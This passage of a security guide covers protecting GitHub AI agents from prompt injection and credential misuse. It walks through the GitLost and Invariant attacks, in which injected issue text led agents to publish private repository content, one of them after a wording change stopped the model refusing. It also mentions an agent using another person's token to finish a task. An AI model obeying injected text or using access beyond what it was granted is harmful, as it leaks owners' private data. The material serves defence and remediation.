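| Claude Code on the web | The harness, the code and a short-lived session credential | The credential, the repository for API requests, and whether a push is an ordinary branch update | Pushing tags, downloading other projects' archives and using GraphQL |
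| Managed Agents | The code and the agent's shell and file tools, with no GitHub token according to the developer reference | Which vault credential matches the MCP server | Opening a pull request, which needs an MCP connection as well as Git access |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | The agent, the code, the runner's build tools and possibly a read-only token | The fields, number, target and text of each requested write | Reviewing strangers' work under the default filter, and any task that depends on the result of an earlier write |

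The last difficulty is that GitHub makes the changes only after the agent has exited, so the agent can't open an issue, read the reply and respond in the same run. But it can refer to an issue that doesn't exist yet by using a placeholder, which the later job replaces with the real issue number.

Claude Code on the web and Managed Agents suit longer coding tasks better, because the agent can push its work, see the result and continue. They rely more on GitHub's rules and the connected account's permissions to limit what the agent may change.

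The review agent has a much simpler job, since it reads one pull request and posts one comment. Agentic Workflows fits this well, and the delay before posting hardly matters. But to review strangers' pull requests automatically, the maintainer has to lower the trust threshold that would otherwise keep most injected text away from the agent. Protection then comes mainly from the agent's lack of write access and the checks on its comment.

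## What an agent can still do without holding the token

A hijacked agent with no token can still ask a proxy, or a service such as GitHub's, to use one on its behalf. Security researchers call the proxy or service a confused deputy when it uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with a compiler that had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Kenney and colleagues see the same failure in an agent that has broad authority and accepts instructions from an untrusted source.

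A credential-injecting proxy doesn't prevent an agent from acting on hidden instructions. Suppose the review agent praises one pull request because the code is sound, and another because it followed a hidden instruction in the text. It sends both reviews in the same form to the same service, so the proxy adds the token to both requests. The token identifies an account to GitHub, but GitHub can't determine whose instruction the agent was following.

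### GitLost

In July 2026 Noma Security disclosed an attack of this kind that it named GitLost. Its research lead, Sasi Levi, got an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows to publish a file from a private repository, even though the agent's container never held the token that gave access to the file.

The workflow answered newly assigned issues. mcp.directory's *GitLost* examined the files that Noma left public and describes this configuration:

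| Setting | Value in Noma's test |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone assigns an issue |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Declared permissions | Read the code, issues and pull requests of the workflow's own repository |
| Permitted write | One comment |
| Access to GitHub | GitHub's MCP server in read-only mode, using a separate token that also covered a private repository |

The attack had four steps:

1. The researchers opened an issue in the public repository, written as a routine message from a sales executive. It raised a point about a login page, then asked for the README file of the public repository and the README file of a private one.
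2. They assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent requested both files through the MCP server, which used its own token to fetch them.
4. The agent answered every point in the message, and a later job posted the answer as a public comment.

The private README held only a title and a short line of text, but the agent could have published any other file the token could read. After an attacker opens an issue, someone in the project or an automatic rule still has to assign it. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma told The Register an attacker only had to open an issue "and wait", which omits this step.

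### Why GitHub's checks let the file through

Most of GitHub's protections targeted other kinds of harm. Read-only access stopped the agent from changing the private repository, but the leak only required reading. The job that posted the comment checked that the workflow allowed a comment but had no rule against including private text. GitHub (2025) had also added a scan for secrets in MCP calls that involve public repositories, but an ordinary README contains no credentials to find.

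The model was a further obstacle. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that the researchers tried several variations before adding a single connecting word worked. Noma says the word led the model to "reframe its output rather than refuse it". mcp.directory concludes that the same word defeated the separate threat-detection job, but Noma's phrase refers to a refusal, so it is better evidence about the agent's model than about that job. Noma's result shows that the attack can work but does not include a success rate.

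The trust filter hides outsiders' text in public repositories by default, and mcp.directory lists it among the active defences, so it is harder to explain why the filter didn't hide the issue. If the researchers posted the issue from the repository owner's account, the filter would have treated it as trusted. The filter might then have hidden a real stranger's issue under its default settings, and the attack would have needed a maintainer who had lowered the filter's threshold, as the review agent's maintainer has to do.

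In public repositories, an earlier version of Agentic Workflows automatically turned on a "lockdown", which GitHub described as keeping the workflow's token away from private repositories. On March 17, GitHub replaced the automatic lockdown with the trust filter, which controls whose text the agent reads. Unless the maintainer also restricts the repositories, the agent can read every repository its token covers. Noma's compiled workflow used the newer settings. If lockdown worked as GitHub described, it would have stopped GitLost even with the same broad token.

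### A flaw or a misconfiguration?

Several developers objected on Noma's test issue that the researchers had created a token with access to a private repository, handed it to an agent that answers strangers, and then reported the outcome as GitHub's vulnerability. One pointed out that GitHub's documentation tells users to grant access to as few repositories as possible. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also calls the workflow misconfigured.

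According to GitHub's documentation, the agent can by default read the current repository and public ones, but it needs an extra token to read another private repository. A maintainer can supply that token by saving it as a secret under a reserved name, and the workflow file doesn't have to mention the secret. Someone who checks only that file could see the modest permissions in Noma's example and miss the broader access.

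mcp.directory replies to the critics that any proof of concept has to set up the condition it demonstrates, and that the useful question is how many organisations have a similar setup. It guesses that the number is above zero, and nobody has published a count.

Noma told GitHub about the finding before publishing it and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reports that GitHub had not added the note and did not respond to The Register. When mcp.directory published its account, there was no CVE and no code fix.

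The leak required the maintainer's mistake, so "misconfiguration" is accurate, but it is incomplete. GitHub could detect when a workflow running in a public repository had an agent reading from a private one, and its software had previously blocked that combination. Granting a broad token is a common and predictable mistake, so the default settings of a product that runs unattended on strangers' text should prevent a leak even when a maintainer makes that mistake.

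### The same leak in May 2025

Levi distinguishes GitLost from earlier prompt injections, which in Levi's view mainly changed what an agent said. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi calls the agent "a credentialed actor" with access that the attacker lacks. That describes a confused deputy well, but Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) had demonstrated nearly the same leak more than a year earlier.

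Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant, a security company, connected Claude Desktop to a demonstration GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server. The account had a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They placed a malicious issue in the public repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude read the private repositories and opened a public pull request that revealed the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

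Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, so the confirmation may not help. In GitLost, the workflow ran without supervision, so no user had to be careless.

Every tool in Invariant's test worked as designed, so the company argued that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing its MCP server alone, and that the system running the agent had to control how data moved between tools. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls the case a lethal trifecta, meaning that the agent had access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Keeping the token from the agent removes none of these if the agent can still use the token to read private data.

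### Bigger bills and new keys

The review agent works only on public code, so it has no private files to leak, but a stranger can still run up its model bill. The stranger can write a test script that sends its own calls through the proxy, or open an overly long pull request that makes an ordinary review expensive, as in Isbarov and colleagues' tests.

More seriously, an attacker can have the agent call a function that creates or returns a credential. The attacker can then use that credential elsewhere after the job ends, even though the original token never left the proxy.

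| What the hijacked agent requests | What the attacker gains | Does a secret have to leave the sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub adds the attacker's SSH key to the repository | Continuing access with a key the attacker already has | No |
| Amazon's cloud creates a new access key | A new secret key, returned in the response | Yes |
| A secret store returns a saved password | The password, returned in the response | Yes |

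An attacker who uses an SSH key needs to supply only the public key, which can appear openly in the injected text. The private key stays on the attacker's machine, so an egress filter or secret scanner has no secret to detect. Masking responses also does little to hide a new access key, because the key doesn't match the secret that the proxy has stored.

These requests succeed only if the proxy's token has administrative permissions. The review agent's GITHUB_TOKEN can't add an SSH key. The attack becomes possible if a maintainer gives the proxy a personal token with full rights, perhaps because the agent can't read it. Keeping a token out of the sandbox is therefore a poor reason to give it broader permissions.

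### How Corvic rates the remaining risk

Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding a vault like Corvic's. They scored each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two scores, so the maximum rating is 25.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Theft by sending the credential to another site | 20 | 4 |
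| Finding the credential in the running sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the authors' judgments about the kind of product their employer offers. They are meant for setting priorities, so the fall from 20 to 4 doesn't mean the vault prevents 80% of thefts. None of the 16 probes in their experiments attempted a prompt injection or tested what an over-privileged connector could do, so those two ratings aren't based on measurements.

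The order is still plausible. A vault hides the token's value, so it most reduces the threats that involve finding or copying that value. A token with write permission keeps that permission inside the vault, which Kenney and colleagues say is why the over-privileged connector barely improves. GitLost fits that rating well, since the gateway hid the token but the agent still used the token's excessive access.

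### Testing the remedies

The table applies five remedies to the misuses above. It assumes that the maintainer has configured each one correctly.

| Remedy | Publishing a private file | Adding an attacker's key | Running up the bill | Posting a false review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits by method and path | Stops it | Stops it | No | No |
| One repository per session | Stops it | No | No | No |
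| Human approval | If the person notices | If the person notices | No, the model has already run | If the person notices |
| Spending cap | No | No | Limits the loss | No |
| Tracking private data | Stops it | No | No | No |

A web request has a method, such as GET to read or POST to create, and a path that identifies what it acts on. Kenney and colleagues recommend that software outside the model check both, along with the request's contents and volume. For the review agent, the proxy could allow GET requests within the project's repository and POST requests only to the reviews of the pull request that started the job. It would then block requests to close a pull request, add an SSH key or read another repository.

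These rules need care with GitHub because an agent posts a review to the same path whether it comments on a change or approves it, and only the request body specifies which. To stop a hijacked agent from approving a stranger's code, the proxy has to check the body and accept only comments. The agent could still post false comments.

Invariant proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, using a rule that compares the agent's calls and raises an error if two of them name different repositories. In Invariant's test, the agent first read an issue in a public repository, so the rule would have blocked its calls to the private ones.

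The rule is weaker if the outsider's text reaches the agent without a tool call, for instance because the workflow puts the issue straight into the prompt. The agent's first call could then be to the private repository, which would become the session's permitted one. If a separate service that the rule doesn't cover posts the comment, the private text still leaks. GitHub's "current" setting avoids this by fixing the repository before the agent starts, but an agent restricted this way can't look up code in a related private project. A token that covers only one repository gives the same protection even if someone changes the setting.

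Kenney and colleagues would require human approval for deletions, publishing outside the organisation, privilege changes, bulk exports and expensive calls. A coding agent rarely does most of these, but the review agent publishes something on every run.

How well human approval works also depends on what the reviewer sees. In GitLost, the private README looked like an ordinary answer alongside two others, and a busy maintainer could have approved it. A warning that the answer contained text from a private repository would have made the problem much easier to spot. The software can give that warning only if it records where the agent's data came from.

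**Spending caps.** The proxy can enforce a spending cap on each job, which slows an attacker trying to exhaust the budget and stop the reviews. With a budget of $50 a day and a cap of $2 per job, an attacker needs at least 25 jobs to exhaust the budget, whereas one runaway job could do it without the cap. The maintainer could also limit how many jobs each account may start, although an attacker can open more accounts. A very low spending cap would cut off reviews of large but legitimate changes.

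### Tracking private data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them whenever the agent tries to send something out. In Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, tools carry labels from their inputs to their results, the program running the agent carries them into later calls, and a policy engine allows or blocks each call. Microsoft also treats a rendered link to an unapproved site as a public channel, which would cover the image that leaked a token from OpenHands.

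GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out the rule for secrecy. Each label is a set of tags that record which private sources the data came from. The agent may write to a destination only if

agent's secrecy tags ⊆ destination's secrecy tags,

meaning that the destination must already have every tag the agent has. A public issue has none. Applied to GitLost, the rule works like this:

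| Agent's action | Agent's tags afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the public issue | None | Allowed |
| Reads the public README | None | Allowed |
| Reads the private README | The private repository's tag | Allowed, if the policy permits that repository |
| Posts to the public issue | The private repository's tag | Blocked, because the issue lacks the tag |

The check doesn't depend on the wording of the issue or on whether the model recognises an attack. Encoding the README wouldn't evade the check, because the tag is attached to the agent and remains regardless of what the agent writes.

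This strictness also blocks harmless writes. Once the agent has read one private file, it can't post anything to a public issue, even a comment unrelated to the file. A stranger could stop the agent from posting a legitimate answer by asking it to read a private file first.

CaMeL, a research design, can be more precise because it tracks individual values. It uses the trusted user's request to work out the steps of the task and how data will move, then checks each tool call against a policy. Text in an issue can supply data for those steps but can't add a step that reads another repository. This suits a task such as "summarise this issue and add a label". It is less useful for a workflow like Noma's, where the maintainer in effect told the agent to answer whatever the issue asked, because that instruction leaves most of the steps open.

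When GitHub Next wrote its post, Agentic Workflows tracked secrecy but did not enforce it, and GitHub Next acknowledged that the trust filter couldn't prevent leaks between repositories. GitHub's *MCP Gateway Configuration* now describes two controls that prevent such leaks. By default, if the gateway detects that it is running in a public repository, it lets the agent read only public repositories. A second setting marks the output as public and blocks any agent that has accumulated a secrecy tag. Either control would have stopped GitLost, although GitHub does not link them to it.

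Maintainers can turn both off. GitHub added this option on July 12, six days after Noma's disclosure. The code change, *feat* (2026), notes that the specification already defined the controls. A stricter compilation mode rejects the blanket exemption but still accepts exemptions for named servers. If a compiled workflow lacks the setting that marks its output as public, the gateway falls back to the older rule, so maintainers should recompile older workflows.

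The labels cover only data that passes through a component that can label it. GitHub Next explains that each new source, such as an issue tracker, needs its own guard to determine who may read the source's contents. A key that the agent finds in a file on the runner may have no label, in which case the gateway would let the agent publish it.

The secrecy rule does not interfere with the review agent's work, because everything the agent is supposed to read is public. The matching rule for trust would be unworkable, because it would bar an agent that has read a stranger's text from writing to anything that requires more trusted input, and the review agent's job is to read strangers' text. The maintainer therefore has to treat the review as advice from a program that the pull request's author may have influenced, and read the code before merging it.

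## Detecting leaks and revoking tokens

Any of these defences can fail, so the maintainer also needs a way to notice a theft. Detection matters most for a model API key that doesn't expire.

### How secret scanning recognises a token

GitHub automatically scans public repositories for secrets. Most of its detectors are patterns that describe a token's format, such as a fixed prefix followed by a certain number of letters and digits. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for particular services' tokens, and a few for generic secrets such as private keys. GitHub can respond to a match in three ways:

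- Push protection blocks a push that contains a recognised token. The person pushing can override the block, and GitHub then alerts the maintainers.
- If the token is already in the repository, GitHub alerts the maintainers.
- If the token's issuer belongs to GitHub's partner programme, GitHub reports the token to the issuer, which decides whether to revoke it.

GitHub turned on push protection by default for public repositories in February 2024, as its *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) announced. Push protection blocks only the newest token formats it can confidently identify, because a false match would interrupt legitimate work. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) estimates that it has roughly halved the rate at which recognised credentials reach public code. But it doesn't block Gemini keys, which look the same as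 the Google Maps keys developers legitimately publish.

*GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GitHub blocks about 30% of newly detected secrets and finds the other 70% after exposure. GitHub's new AI classifier examines the surrounding code to identify passwords that have no fixed format, and GitHub expects the classifier to more than double the number of secrets that can be blocked. Maintainers can also stop a pull request from merging if it introduces a detected secret (GitHub, *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging*, 2026). In a public repository, though, anyone can already read the secret in the pull request.

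A pattern can miss a token that is encoded, split between comments, or changed even slightly, such as the one without its prefix in Microsoft's test of Claude Code. GitHub's scanner supports some types of token in Base64, a common encoding. GitHub's current list of these types includes ordinary Anthropic API keys but not Anthropic's admin keys. Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live* is therefore too broad in stating that the scanner doesn't catch secrets in Base64. An attacker can still choose a different encoding, or have the agent upload the token to the model provider, where GitHub's scanner has no access.

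### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake login that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Lance Spitzner with formalising the idea. *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) described how the software company Atlassian deployed many decoy Amazon keys.

A decoy credential can reveal a leak in two ways. A program can search the agent's output for the decoy's exact text, but it will miss the decoy if the agent has encoded it. The service that issued the decoy can also report any attempt to use it, which works even if the agent encoded it, because the thief has to decode it before trying it.

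The review agent's maintainer could put a decoy Amazon key in the sandbox's environment. The agent doesn't need Amazon and the egress filter blocks it, so any attempt to use the key that reaches Amazon almost certainly comes from someone who has copied it. The file that Copilot published in Comment and Control would have included such a decoy.

A thief who takes only the real tokens doesn't trigger the alarm. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, estimate the chance of detection when a thief takes one credential at random:

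P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β),

where m is the number of real credentials, k is the number of decoys, and β is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. Their text detector missed about 1%. With the review agent's two real tokens, two decoys would give a 49.5% chance of detection, and eight would give 79.2%.

The formula holds only if the thief can't distinguish the decoys from the real tokens. On a runner, the thief often can, because the harness reads the model API key from a variable with a known name. The chance of detection then falls towards zero. Even if a decoy does trigger an alarm, the thief may already have taken the real tokens.

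Decoys work better in a sandbox that holds no real tokens. A credential-injecting proxy keeps real tokens out of the sandbox, so any credential a thief copies from it and tries could be a decoy. The decoy has to look real, unlike Docker's "proxy-managed" placeholder. It still wouldn't detect an attacker who misuses the agent's access without copying a credential, as in GitLost.

The agent might also use a decoy credential when nobody is attacking it, much as Claude Opus 4.6 used someone else's GitHub token to finish a task. The maintainer would want to know about that too.

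### Looking for a leak inside the model

Chauhan and Revankar also tested whether a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, show that it is about to reveal a credential. Their monitor reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For each of the last quarter of the model's layers, it calculates a distance from normal behaviour:

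d = √( Σᵢ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + 0.001) ).

Here zᵢ is one activation, and μᵢ and σᵢ² are its mean and variance over 500 harmless prompts. The 0.001 keeps the calculation stable when the variance is close to zero. A small neural network combines the distances from all these layers and determines whether to raise an alarm.

A second monitor estimates how much of a secret the model has revealed over a conversation, to catch attackers who extract the secret a little at a time.

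The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5, all far smaller than the models behind commercial coding agents. They took the single-reply attacks from four public collections with 2,439 prompts in total and tested on a subset they had not used for training. They measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. For the second monitor, they wrote 50 artificial 20-turn conversations, each with four to eight attempts to leak part of a secret.

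| Monitor | Test | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for decoys in the output | Single replies | 30% | 0% |
| Activations only | Single replies | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full system without activations | Single replies | 71% | 0.8% |
| Full system | Single replies | 94% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on each turn | 50 conversations | 12% | 4% |
| Running total of leakage | 50 conversations | 90% | 0% |

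In a separate test on the larger Qwen model, the activation monitor did even better, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.990. That score requires catching at least 98% of attacks, compared with 88% in the table, which suggests that performance depends heavily on the choice of prompts. The 90% result for conversations is 45 out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%.

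A false-alarm rate of 1.8% also matters more when an agent calls its model many times. If a harmless review took 20 calls and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.982²⁰, or about 30%.

The study excludes credentials passed in tool calls, which Chauhan and Revankar call a "severe structural blind spot". For the review agent, this case matters most, because the agent posts comments, runs shell commands and uploads files through tools. The experiments also put the credentials in the prompt, whereas the agent's tokens are usually outside the model's context until a tool reads them. The researchers recommend checking the contents of each tool call before the harness carries it out, but they did not test this.

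The running total would help the review agent even less. It can rise by at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09 bits per turn, and the limit in the test was 10 bits, so it can't reach the limit before the third turn. But the agent can publish a whole token in one comment. The activation monitor also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models such as Claude don't have, so only the provider could run it.

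### How many secrets leak

GitHub estimates that a new secret appears in public code about every two seconds, or roughly 16 million a year. Docker reports that GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, counted 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025. Kenney and colleagues caution that GitGuardian's counts are a vendor's measurements, not a census, because they depend on what its detectors recognise and may include secrets that never worked.

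GitGuardian reports a 34% increase over 2024. But its new total is only about 21% above the 23.8 million it originally published for that year, so it has probably revised the earlier count.

SecurityBrief reports GitGuardian's finding that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% across GitHub. GitHub found no detectable trend in the share of public pushes containing a secret from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, although the growing use of agents should raise the overall rate if they do leak twice as often. Commits made with agents may have been too few to affect the overall rate, or the two companies may count different kinds of secret.

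Truffle Security, which also sells a scanner, has stronger evidence because it tested each credential with the service that issued it. It searched a snapshot of 224 million public repositories and found 543,699 credentials that still worked in July 2026. GitHub's default settings would not have blocked 51.8% of them. Some leaked credentials, such as GitHub App private keys, can also produce new tokens. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 of these keys that still worked, some with administrative access.

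### Minutes to first use, weeks to revocation

Two small experiments measured how soon strangers use an exposed key. In *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus, a start-up that sells repository monitoring, put a working Amazon key in each of 75 private repositories, then made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. In CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), researchers left decoy Amazon keys on a web server that resembled AI infrastructure.

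| What the source measured | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From a thief reading a key on a web server to its first use | About 30 to 105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh | CyberDesserts |
| From a repository becoming public to the earliest use of a key | 6 minutes | Codatus |
| From a repository becoming public to Amazon restricting the key | 4.5 to 9 hours | Codatus |
| Manual revocation of an exposed secret | About 40 days on average; over 90 days for one in five | GitHub, in Pogorelec |
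| Age of leaked credentials that still worked | Median of 784 days | Truffle Security |

The last two figures describe different groups of secrets. Truffle's sample contains only credentials that nobody had revoked, in files at least 354 days old, so its median of 784 days was bound to be long and doesn't show how long a typical leak lasts. Both experiments used Amazon keys, and thieves may take longer to try a GitHub token or a model API key.

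Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX, an agentic hacking framework, to search GitHub for application secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian, reports that in one case the agent began taking data from a cloud secret store five minutes after starting its search. When some requests failed because they used the wrong API version, the agent corrected them within about 28 seconds.

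A maintainer who revokes a leaked token by hand after an alert will often be too late to prevent its first use, but revocation can still prevent later and more serious uses. In Codatus' test, 134 of the 139 uses by outsiders only checked that a key worked, and the other five explored the account.

### What to do after a suspected leak

LiteLLM, which makes an open-source gateway for model calls, suffered a serious attack because it failed to revoke a leaked key. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that on May 27, 2026, a commit to a public repository exposed the master key for LiteLLM's agent platform. The developers quickly overwrote the commit and flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

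On October 10, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and steal the GitHub token that the platform's agents used to open pull requests. The token had the full access of an organisation owner. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens, and on October 21 published a version of LiteLLM's Python package that stole users' credentials.

The maintainer of the review agent should respond to a suspected leak in this order:

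1. **Revoke the token.** The maintainer deletes the model API key at the provider and cancels the job to end the GITHUB_TOKEN. This comes before any investigation, because a thief may need only minutes. Deleting the comment or commit isn't enough, since copies can survive in Git history, forks and logs, according to GitHub's *Secret leakage risks*. In Codatus' test, 38 of the 139 uses came after the repository was private again.
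2. **List what the token could reach.** The list includes repositories, stored files and any other credentials the token could expose. LiteLLM's master key gave access to a GitHub token, so the company needed to revoke both.
3. **Read the proxy's and providers' logs.** The search should start from the earliest possible exposure. It should cover new SSH keys, access keys and cloud sign-in rules, which can keep working after the stolen token stops.
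4. **Replace the token.** The maintainer first fixes the flaw that exposed the old token, then issues a new one with only the permissions the agent needs.

Truffle Security recommends generating a new key immediately after invalidating the old one. That makes sense for a service that customers depend on, but the review agent can stay offline for a day. A new key in the same sandbox would also be exposed to the same attack.

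### Which logs a proxy makes possible

If the token is in the sandbox, the provider's log may not show which requests came from the agent and which came from a thief. If only the proxy holds the token, every legitimate request passes through the proxy, which can record the time, job, destination, method, path, and which stored credential it added. Docker's proxy, for example, logs every connection it allows or denies.

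The maintainer can then compare the two logs:

| Provider's log | Proxy's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A request with the maintainer's token | The same request | Normal work or misuse in place |
| A request with the maintainer's token | No such request | Someone has a copy of the token |
| Nothing in the maintainer's account | A rejected request with an unknown key | The agent tried to use an attacker's account |

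If a provider shows only total usage for each key, the maintainer can compare totals. To distinguish normal work from misuse, the maintainer has to check whether the requests fit the agent's task. Datadog's *Coordinated GitHub API enumeration* describes campaigns that map GitHub organisations mainly through the GraphQL interface. If the review agent posts only through the REST interface, any GraphQL request with its token would be suspicious.

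Provider logs can arrive late or be incomplete. CyberDesserts notes that Amazon typically delivers its activity logs 5 to 15 minutes after a request, by which time a thief may have finished exploring the account. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM deleted the workflow runs used to steal the engineers' tokens. The maintainer should therefore store the proxy's logs where neither the agent nor its tokens can be used to change them.

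Logs must not contain the tokens themselves. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug in its gateway that could copy authentication headers, including API keys, into spending logs and monitoring data. A proxy should record a credential's name but not its value.
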